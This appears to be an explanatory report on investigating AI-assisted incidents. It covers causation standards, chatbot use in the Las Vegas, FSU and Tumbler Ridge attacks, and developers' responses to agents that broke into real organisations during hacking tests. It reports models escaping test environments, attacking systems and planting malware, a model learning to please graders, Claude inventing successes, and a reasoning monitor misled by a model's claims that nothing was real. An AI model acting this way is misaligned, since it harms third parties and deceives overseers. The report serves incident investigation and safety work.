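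Small differences in the setup can also change the replies. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it treats paid American accounts like those used in the tests as lower-risk than free or foreign ones, and moderates them differently. For a replay, investigators therefore need the same type of account as the suspect had. They also need complete logs. Two of the platforms GAO tested later removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. If the same happened to a suspect's account, the copy on his laptop might lack the most important answers, and investigators would have to ask the company whether it had kept them.

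These cheaper methods can narrow the dispute enough to make a small trial practical. In the hospital case, the experts might agree that the office worker could have managed every step but one. Investigators could then recruit people with similar programming experience, give half the chatbot and half a search engine, and let them all attempt that step on a practice network for an afternoon. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. An *R* of 2 from this trial would apply to people who could manage all the other steps, as the office worker could.

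## Deciding whether the capabilities made the misuse plausible

Suppose a trial shows that people with the office worker's experience succeed twice as often with the chatbot as without it. Investigators still have to combine that result with the logs and the retest, and reach a conclusion about one man and one attack. They can draw four conclusions, which people often confuse:

1. The system could have done what people say it did.
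2. It did do it.
3. The harm needed it, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the system's part.
4. The developer should have foreseen it.

If the harm could not have happened without the system, then the system was able to contribute and did. But a system can be able to contribute, and even do so, without the harm depending on it. A chatbot may be able to write a threatening letter that the suspect wrote himself, or it may have written the letter for someone who would otherwise have written much the same thing.

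A log can also be strong evidence against a suspect even when it is weak evidence against the chatbot. CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* mentions a man suspected of killing two University of South Florida students. Before they disappeared, he allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a body. The question bears on what he intended, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT helped him kill anyone.

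| Finding | Evidence it needs | What is not enough | Closest legal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system could have done it | A retest in the incident configuration, or one verified success | A general capability rating | None for past events |
| It did it | Both sides of the conversation, matched with what the person then did | Proof that it could | "Directly or indirectly leads to" (EU) |
| The harm needed it | A comparison with the best realistic alternative | A log full of helpful answers | "More likely than not" (civil cases) |
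| The developer should have foreseen it | What the developer knew beforehand, such as test results, earlier incidents and staff warnings | The fact that it happened | "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" (EU); "foreseeable and material risk" (California) |

### Legal standards

The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems interprets "directly or indirectly" mainly as a test of necessity. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

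The words "in its concrete form" make the Commission's test easier to satisfy than it looks. If a chatbot enables someone to attack in March instead of June, the people hurt in March would not have been hurt without it, even if the attacker would have hurt others in June. An investigator who asks whether any attack would have happened without the chatbot applies a stricter test.

In one of the draft's examples of indirect causation, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on the result. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants. All the examples involve people relying on the system for ordinary work, not attackers. The draft also limits causation to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes wrong or unexpected use. A provider can therefore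 dispute causation by arguing that nobody could have expected what the user did. This argument mixes the third finding with the fourth.

The draft excludes general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission has published a reporting template for serious incidents involving these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident, and the inputs, outputs and safeguard failures involved. These details would help an investigator reconstruct what a model did, but they include no standard for how much its output must have contributed to the incident.

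California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to harm on a very large scale. It sets no numerical threshold for "materially". The definition excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles a comparison with other means, but it depends on whether the information is available, not whether a particular person would have found and understood it.

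The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the state reporting laws refers to future risk, so an incident could qualify even if the model caused no serious harm.

In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Under the attributable-share formula, this corresponds to a success rate more than twice as high with the AI as without it. The match is rough because the ratio describes a group, and the defendant may have been more or less capable than that group. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which such a ratio could not provide by itself.

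No regulator appears to have published a test for deciding whether an AI system's capabilities made a particular misuse plausible, or a figure for how much help counts as material. Investigators therefore have to state their own standard. A workable one is that an alleged course of events is plausible if:

- the system, in the incident configuration, could perform each step that people attribute to it;
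- the chance of completing all the steps, in the number of attempts actually made, is not negligible;
- no reliable record contradicts the account.

This standard is deliberately low. Meeting it is a good reason to continue an investigation, but it doesn't justify blaming the system or its developer.

### What the incident itself proves

One verified success refutes a claim that a system cannot do something. If OpenAI had claimed before July 2026 that its agents could not use exposed credentials to run their own code on another company's servers, the attack on Hugging Face would have disproved it. The claim would remain false even if the agents failed every later retest, although those failures might show that the conditions had been unusual. Ortega counts any event that weakens a claim in a safety case as an incident, and an event that refutes one is the clearest kind.

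To verify a success, investigators need records showing that the system took the step and that the step worked. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes invented successes, so its messages would have misled anyone who relied on them alone. Any claim about what a system can do also has to match the conditions under which it succeeded. For example, a success by hundreds of cooperating agents doesn't show what one agent could do.

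Claims about how much a system helps its users are harder to refute. If a developer has claimed that its chatbot gives non-specialists no significant help, one non-specialist's successful attack doesn't disprove this, since a few would succeed without the chatbot.

A single success doesn't establish a success rate. Investigators are examining the event because it succeeded, and they usually don't know how many similar attempts failed without anyone noticing. One success would suggest a rate of about one in 200 if 200 people had asked the chatbot for the same kind of help, but about one in two million if two million had asked. The provider can often estimate the number of attempts from its logs, so investigators should ask for that estimate.

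Succeeding at a harder task shows more skill. Arnold and Llerena relay several questions Stephen Casper raised about the Hugging Face attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions or incentives had pushed the agents towards it, and how the systems differed from the public versions. Escaping a badly configured environment takes less skill than escaping a well-configured one, even if the damage afterwards is the same.

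### An invented example with four steps

The case and the numbers below are invented. A man with no security training uses a chatbot to break into a furniture retailer's ordering system and shut it down. Investigators have tested people with a similar background and estimated how often they complete each of the four steps. The steps are independent, so the chance of completing all four is the product of the rates.

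| Step | With the AI, safeguards off | With the AI, safeguards on | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get access | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adapt a tool to the network | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Disrupt the system | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four, one attempt | 14.4% | 3.6% | 0.72% |
| All four at least once in 20 independent attempts | about 96% | about 52% | about 13% |

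With safeguards off, the attack is plausible even if he tried only once, because a single attempt had a one-in-seven chance of success. If he tried 20 times, success was close to certain with safeguards off and about as likely as not with them on.

Repeated attempts can partly replace the AI. Twenty attempts without it give almost the same chance of success as one attempt with it (13.5% against 14.4%). The more attempts he made, the less certain it is that the harm needed the AI. With safeguards off and a single attempt, success is 20 times as likely with the AI, so 95% of successes are attributable to it. That share falls to 86% for 20 attempts and to 24% for 200, by which point about three quarters of people like him would have succeeded without the AI.

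The most doubtful number in the table is the 0.05 for adapting the tool without the AI. Suppose it comes from a test in which one person out of 20 managed the step. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1% to 24%, so the true rate could be 20%. The next table shows the difference this makes over 20 attempts.

| Rate of adapting the tool without the AI | Safeguards | Success with the AI | Success without the AI | Share attributable to the AI |
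|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Off | 96% | 13% | 86% |
| 5% | On | 52% | 13% | 74% |
| 20% | Off | 96% | 44% | 54% |
| 20% | On | 78% | 44% | 43% |

The success rate with the AI is higher in the last row than in the second because a man who can do the step alone one time in five will sometimes succeed even when the chatbot refuses. That also lowers the share of successes that needed the AI to below half. An investigator who applied the civil standard of "more likely than not" mechanically would conclude that the harm probably needed the AI in the first three rows but not in the fourth. The finding that the AI could have done the step is the same in all four rows.

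The overall chance of success also depends on whether attempts are independent. The 0.4 for adapting the tool might mean that each person succeeds in 40% of attempts, or that 40% of people can do it with the AI's help and the rest never can. In the second case, repeated attempts don't help people who lack the ability, so the overall chance after 20 attempts is 40% instead of 96%. If the rate with safeguards on also reflects the share of people who can do it, the overall chance with safeguards is 10% instead of 52%. Investigators can often tell which interpretation is closer to the truth by giving each test participant several tries.

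Such numbers are a reason to look for the man's logs, but a poor substitute for them. Suppose nobody knows whether he used the AI, he tried once with safeguards off, and one in ten people like him would have used it. Among 10,000 such people, 1,000 would use the AI and 144 of them would succeed, while about 65 of the other 9,000 would succeed without it. So 69% of the successful attackers would have used the AI, which makes it more likely than not that he did. But the calculation would give the same answer for every successful attacker of this kind, including those who never opened the chatbot.

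### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, US Army special forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did virtually no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025). The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, thought that Livelsberger had probably planned something more damaging and that the steel-sided vehicle had absorbed much of the force.

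Police said that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He asked it about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. MPR News (2025) quotes McMahill calling the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and saying he knew of no earlier case on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device". Fortune (2025) later reported that police were still examining Livelsberger's laptop, phone and watch when they said this.

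OpenAI said in an emailed statement, reported by Police1, that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, together with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Experts disagreed about whether the chatbot's role should cause concern, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

ChatGPT could clearly answer questions of this kind, so the first finding is easy to make. It is less clear whether its answers were right, because the police mostly described what Livelsberger asked.

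The second point is partly established. He asked ChatGPT the questions shortly before renting the truck, and OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had replied. To say that ChatGPT helped him build the device, police would also have to show that he acted on an answer. An answer about whether fireworks are legal in a particular state helps someone buy materials but doesn't help them build a device.

The third finding was never tested in public. Livelsberger had deployed twice to Afghanistan and may have known more about explosives than a general-purpose chatbot would tell him, and a search engine could have answered the legal question. But a chatbot may have saved him time or answered follow-up questions he would not have wanted to ask a colleague. OpenAI's statement that the information was already public is relevant but doesn't settle the matter. The limited damage is also weak evidence, because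 he might have received poor advice, ignored good advice, or happened to choose a vehicle that contained much of the blast.

Whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse depends on how generally one describes it. OpenAI expected that somebody would ask ChatGPT about explosives, since it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but it could hardly have foreseen this particular attack from a question about fireworks. An investigator has to choose a level of description before answering, and a fair choice is to ask whether a careful developer would have tested for that kind of misuse.

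Nobody seems to have published a test that put Livelsberger's questions to the same version of ChatGPT, with an expert checking the replies or a comparison with what someone of his background could find in the same time without ChatGPT. Because he was dead, there was no criminal trial at which anyone could have demanded such a test. The police officer who used the term "game-changer" was therefore giving an early impression. The evidence supports only the much weaker claim that an attacker consulted ChatGPT while planning.

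### Florida State University

The Florida case has produced more litigation but, so far, no official finding on what ChatGPT contributed. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. A victim's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued him and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* reports her allegations that Ikner discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT for months and learned from it how to operate a weapon and when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

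As in Las Vegas, this answer is about whether the attack needed ChatGPT. It is fairly strong for the busy times, which a student would already know, but may be weaker for how to operate the weapon. If he asked shortly before the attack, an assessor should compare ChatGPT's help with what he could have found and understood in the time he had left, since someone in a hurry may not find the right manual. An assessor could test this with a harmless replica and people who have never handled such a weapon.

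In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A judge considering such a request generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would be enough to support the claims, so a ruling for either side would leave open what ChatGPT actually added.

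### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Some employees had urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after police had identified her as the attacker.

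A Mother Jones journalist reviewed material from her chat history and describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about making and using firearms. In some of them, ChatGPT gave advice on faulty home-made parts. This is more specific than anything in the police account from Las Vegas and is good evidence that she used the chatbot in her preparations. An assessor would still need to know whether the advice was correct, whether she used those parts in the attack, and whether she would have solved the same problems with a search engine or an online forum.

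Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the main complaint of British Columbia's government and the other plaintiffs is that OpenAI did not warn the police. Their lawsuits therefore raise a separate question, which is what would have happened if OpenAI had called the police in June 2025. No test of ChatGPT could answer it, because it depends on what the police would have done and whether they could have taken away her weapons or got her help. Whether or not the chatbot's advice was useful, a court could find that OpenAI should have called the police or that it did not have to.

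The case is unusual because there is direct evidence on foreseeability. OpenAI had reviewed the account and judged that it did not meet the company's threshold of an "imminent and credible risk". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. The internal discussion may be evidence that the decision was unreasonable at the time, depending on what the employees who objected had seen, but the apology is not.

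Officials are still collecting evidence. The province's privacy commissioner has been investigating since June 2026 and is examining, among other things, "the potential for responses to influence behaviour". The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging an order for documents in court. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep most of the conversations in the lawsuits secret. She allowed redactions of one name and of practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. This suggests that the complaints contain such instructions, but nobody has yet said publicly whether the instructions would have worked.

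### Errors in both directions

Knowing the outcome most distorts judgements about what could have been foreseen. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and two of the users later attack someone. A reviewer who knows which two will easily find warning signs in their conversations, but may not notice that hundreds of harmless users wrote similar things. Investigators can guard against this by mixing an attacker's conversations with others the company flagged at about the same time, removing the names, and asking reviewers which ones they would have reported. If most reviewers pick the attacker's, the company probably should have reported them too. The test works only with reviewers who don't recognise the case, so investigators should run it before the conversations become public.

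Investigators shouldn't excuse a developer just because it could not have known the date and place of an attack, since few warnings are that precise. If employees raised an alarm at the time, their concern didn't come from hindsight, but investigators should also count how often the same employees raised alarms about people who then did no harm.

Retesting a later version can also overstate or understate how helpful the original was. Joshi's complaint is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A 2026 model would probably know more but might also refuse more, and these two effects don't reliably cancel out. When only a later version is available, investigators should report what it can do with safeguards off separately from how often it refuses, and treat both as indirect evidence.

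People also mistake refusals for inability. In the invented example, a tester who left the safeguards on would see the chatbot help with the tool one time in ten and might conclude that it was bad at the task. With safeguards off, it succeeds four times as often. A chatbot can also give a warning and still answer, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT gave warnings in the Las Vegas case doesn't show that it refused any questions. But it would be just as wrong to call safeguards worthless because one person got past them, since in the example they cut the chance of success over 20 attempts from 96% to 52%.

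Finally, fluent answers can look competent when they are not. Mother Jones describes a reply in which ChatGPT estimated the casualties of an imagined shooting. The estimate reads like analysis, but the model may have had no basis for it. An expert should check each answer that matters, preferably against a version of the task that someone can safely carry out. Investigators can also underrate a flawed answer. GAO's investigators found errors in the attack plans they obtained from chatbots, but a user who knows the area can correct a wrong map, and the rest of the plan may still save him weeks.

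### A model finding

The following finding for the invented attack on the furniture retailer assumes that the logs are complete and show about 20 attempts with safeguards on.

> The suspect allegedly used the chatbot to get into the retailer's network and adapt the tool that shut down its ordering system. The chatbot could have helped him do this (high confidence), because the same version, with the same safeguards, helped people of similar background complete both steps in a retest. It did help him (high confidence), because the logs contain both sides of the conversation and the retailer's own records show him following the chatbot's instructions within minutes. The harm probably depended on the chatbot (low confidence). Over 20 attempts, the estimated chance of success is 52% with the chatbot and 13% without it, so about three quarters of such successes depend on it. This assumes that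 only 5% of people like the suspect can adapt the tool unaided, a figure from a test of 20 people. If more than about 12% can, the share depending on the chatbot falls below half and this finding no longer holds. A test of 100 people with only five successes would make that unlikely. Evidence that the suspect had carried out a similar attack before would also weaken the finding. Evidence that the filters were off would strengthen it, because the estimated chance of success with the chatbot would rise to 96%. If his attempts were not independent, both estimates would have to be recalculated. There is no finding on whether the developer should have foreseen the harm, because it has not yet handed over its records of earlier misuse or its test results from before release. These findings apply to the version in use on the day of the attack, with its filters on, and to users with no security training.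 They do not give the rate at which users in general succeed in such attacks.

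## Acting on the finding and checking other systems

In the invented attack on the furniture retailer, the filters were on but did not reliably stop the chatbot from helping the attacker adapt his tool, so the developer should start by strengthening them. If someone had switched the filters off, the developer would have to find out who did it and why nobody noticed. If the developer had claimed before release that the chatbot could not adapt such a tool, it would also have to correct that claim. The damage to the retailer is the same in every case, but a repair that works in one case may not work in another.

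| Finding | Main repair | Evidence needed before restoring the system |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard was missing or too weak | Add or strengthen it, and limit access until then | The safeguard stops the incident when testers replay it, and skilled people fail to get past it |
| The developer rated a capability too low | Correct the rating and add the safeguards that the higher level requires | New tests support the rating, and the added safeguards hold against a model of that ability |
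| The test set-up was faulty | Stop the test, fix it and rescore earlier results | Someone has checked the network connections from inside and solved the task by permitted means |
| The model has a harmful propensity | Retrain it or return to an earlier version, and monitor it meanwhile | The behaviour is rarer both in replays of the incident and in new situations |

An incident may need several of these repairs, and the first diagnosis can be wrong. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had mostly written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated.

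In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It had replayed the attack by one of the models, Mythos 5, and edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. A company that acted on the first diagnosis alone would have closed the internet connection but left the model reckless.

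### Restricting, rolling back, retraining and pausing

Restricting access is usually the fastest response to misuse, and it leaves the model unchanged for investigators. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached its Critical cyber level and that only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking skills at first. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have already seen the problems, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed weaknesses before settling on the rating. Restrictions on customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it began inside OpenAI.

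Rolling back means returning to an earlier saved version. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, which suggested that it was learning to please whoever graded it. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version that had not yet learned the habit (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Rolling back loses little work if someone notices the behaviour early. If the behaviour is discovered months after release, there may be no version without it that is worth returning to.

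Retraining can reduce a propensity if the developer knows what caused it. Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed environments, which are practice tasks where models could score highly by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's production models did. That is a good reason to remove such tasks, but Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, so it can't be sure that removing them is enough. Retraining can also backfire if the model learns to avoid detection, and Anthropic adjusted the monitor it uses during training to reduce this risk.

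A pause prevents further harm but doesn't fix the problem by itself. In April, before any of this became public, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put those back only after repairing them. The pause was useful because staff had a defined job and each environment had to pass a new review, although some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

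### What to test before restoring a system

A developer that tests a repair only by repeating the incident may miss the same propensity in a slightly different situation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and added security systems that an agent could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's September simulations, Astra completed supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol.

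Testers also need enough runs. If a behaviour never appears in *N* independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 3/*N*, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no cases. Fifty runs without the behaviour therefore make rates above about 6% unlikely. This is useful for checking a model that used to misbehave in most replays, but it can't show whether a very rare behaviour is still present.

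The developer should decide beforehand how low the rate of severely harmful actions has to be. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic still calls the remaining rate concerning. A company that had promised only an improvement could declare success at 30%.

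Because retraining may leave some of the propensity in place, the safeguards need separate tests. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the original attacks. A new monitor that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

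Restoring access in stages limits the harm from a mistake. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control.

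### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided project by project when work could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Both companies also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The table lists the main pauses and what each company wanted in place before resuming.

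| What stopped | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | More evidence that models behave as intended, tested safeguards, and new safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: its own hacking tests | Briefly | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, a review of recent transcripts, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
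| Anthropic: outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Partners commit to rules on isolation, instructions and monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A similar monitor, with manual review or an updated monitor for the rest |

OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted before starting its largest run, but didn't say how good the results had to be. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence justified the restart on 28 August or OpenAI had just finished the planned work. Some of its new rules are specific enough to audit. For example, if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An auditor could check this against the alert records, but in August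 OpenAI said only that it intended to involve outside organisations. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra, but informing the administration is different from letting it check the repairs.

Anthropic's rules for its partners respond directly to what went wrong. Before every evaluation, partners should confirm that each task is solvable and verify the network settings. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access, so that it can follow the instruction even if someone has left a connection open. Partners can check the steps they carry out themselves, but not whether Anthropic has repaired its training environments.

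METR has broader access to Anthropic's incidents than it had at OpenAI. Under an initial eight-week agreement, it may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. On 31 August, Anthropic was still planning this investigation but had already resumed the partners' tests. METR could later find that a repair was inadequate, but its findings were not a condition for resuming the tests.

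In late September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This could provide the standard that was missing in August, but applying the method to training is not straightforward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context, but a system in training is still changing and may acquire a dangerous skill partway through. The safety case would therefore have to specify which results would stop the run and how often staff would check for them.

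It also matters who reads the safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say safety cases could be useful in both company self-regulation and government regulation. If only the company reads it, outsiders will know no more about the next restart than they did about August's.

### Searching for similar cases

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. On 23 July, two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began searching its past hacking tests for signs that models had reached the internet, and it stopped all hacking tests the same day. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the attacks, so they would not have alerted Anthropic.

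Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that had broken into three organisations. Four runs attacked the same organisation, and the other two attacked one each. The rate is

6 / 141,006 = 1 in 23,501, or about 0.004%

This rate comes from runs in which the models' task was to break into something, the public product's filters were off, and the instructions gave false information about the internet. The same rate in ordinary use would mean about 43 break-ins per million conversations, but Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely there. It cannot confirm this from its review, which covered tests and not customers' conversations.

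Even for the tests, the rate is an average over very different situations. The four runs against one organisation all came from a scenario whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. If Anthropic had run that scenario 400 times, its rate would be one in 100, and most other scenarios might have a rate close to zero. The rate also depends on whether incidents or individual runs are counted, and three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,002.

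The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that it had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Preparing for an outside investigation had improved Anthropic's own search before METR published anything. Replacing the six in the calculation with a seven would be wrong, because the additional run was not among the 141,006.

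Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the July figure, although the models had not become any safer. Anyone who quotes such a rate should say which kinds of transcripts it covers.

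Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence that the search will catch unfamiliar ones. Investigators can test a search by adding transcripts of invented incidents and counting how many it catches. Some of these transcripts should include repeated claims by the model that everything is simulated, because such claims misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

### When a finding applies to other models

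A faulty test can affect every model it is used on. Anthropic's partner Irregular found that the scenario with the unlucky company name had caused problems for several of Irregular's customers. Each customer could have retrained its model without fixing the test, so whoever finds such a fault should notify everyone who uses the test.

When one model has a capability, other models with similar scores often have it too, provided the tests resemble the steps of the incident. The real website lacked several common protections, and Irregular says it was easy for most frontier models to break into. An authority that learns of one such attack should assume that other leading models could do the same, even if nobody has seen them do it.

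Findings about propensity are harder to carry over to other systems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic at first saw this as a possible sign that newer models respond better. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Comparing a single run from each of two models is a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous propensity in one of them.

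Models that share training may also share a propensity, so if investigators trace a behaviour to flawed training tasks, they should first check other models trained on those tasks, including later versions of the same model. They still have to test each one, because later training may have weakened the behaviour. People outside the company may not know which models were trained on the same tasks.

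A developer can restrict a model on its own servers, but if the model has open weights, which anyone can download, the developer cannot recall existing copies, and someone with a copy may be able to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that gap held for the skill in question, restricting a closed model in July would have kept attackers from getting comparable ability only until about November. The delay would still be valuable if software makers and likely targets used it to fix the weaknesses.

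That estimate is about models in general, so it does not give the delay for each skill. The UK AI Security Institute has also warned against generalising from cyber results. If an open model matches a closed one at hacking, investigators should test its biology skills before concluding that it matches there too.

### How much to publish

Other developers can look for the same problem only if they know enough about it. Mythos 5 planted malicious software in a public library of programs, and Anthropic released a transcript of the attack so that others could build on the analysis. In July, Anthropic withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. A company can set a date for reconsidering whether to withhold transcripts, since the need for secrecy usually ends once the victims have fixed their systems. Irregular recommends that companies agree in advance how to share transcripts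 and other forensic evidence, so that they don't have to negotiate during an emergency.

Information that could help competitors has no such expiry date. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The report did not investigate an incident, but incident investigators face the same conflict when the cause lies in confidential training methods. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

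Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which important evidence is missing, but they mostly have to trust METR about what it shows.

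Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The argument about risk is reasonable, since careless developers can also use a method that speeds up research. But it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to go public, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

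METR saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Readers therefore have little evidence for judging whether METR was too cautious or not cautious enough.

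Some omissions are harder to defend because the missing information would not reveal any methods. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic could have published its uncertainty without explaining how its researchers work.

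An outside reviewer who sees both the full and public versions can judge whether each redaction fits its stated reason and whether the two versions lead readers to the same conclusion. METR did part of this in October 2025, when it found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance. The reviewer needs the right to publish its judgement even if it is unfavourable.

For the attack on the furniture retailer, investigators could publish the chatbot's version, the success rates with safeguards on and off, and the number of runs behind them. These details would let others question the finding without helping an attacker much. The investigators could share the prompts and full transcripts in confidence with the authorities and other developers, and the retailer could disclose the weakness in its network after fixing it.
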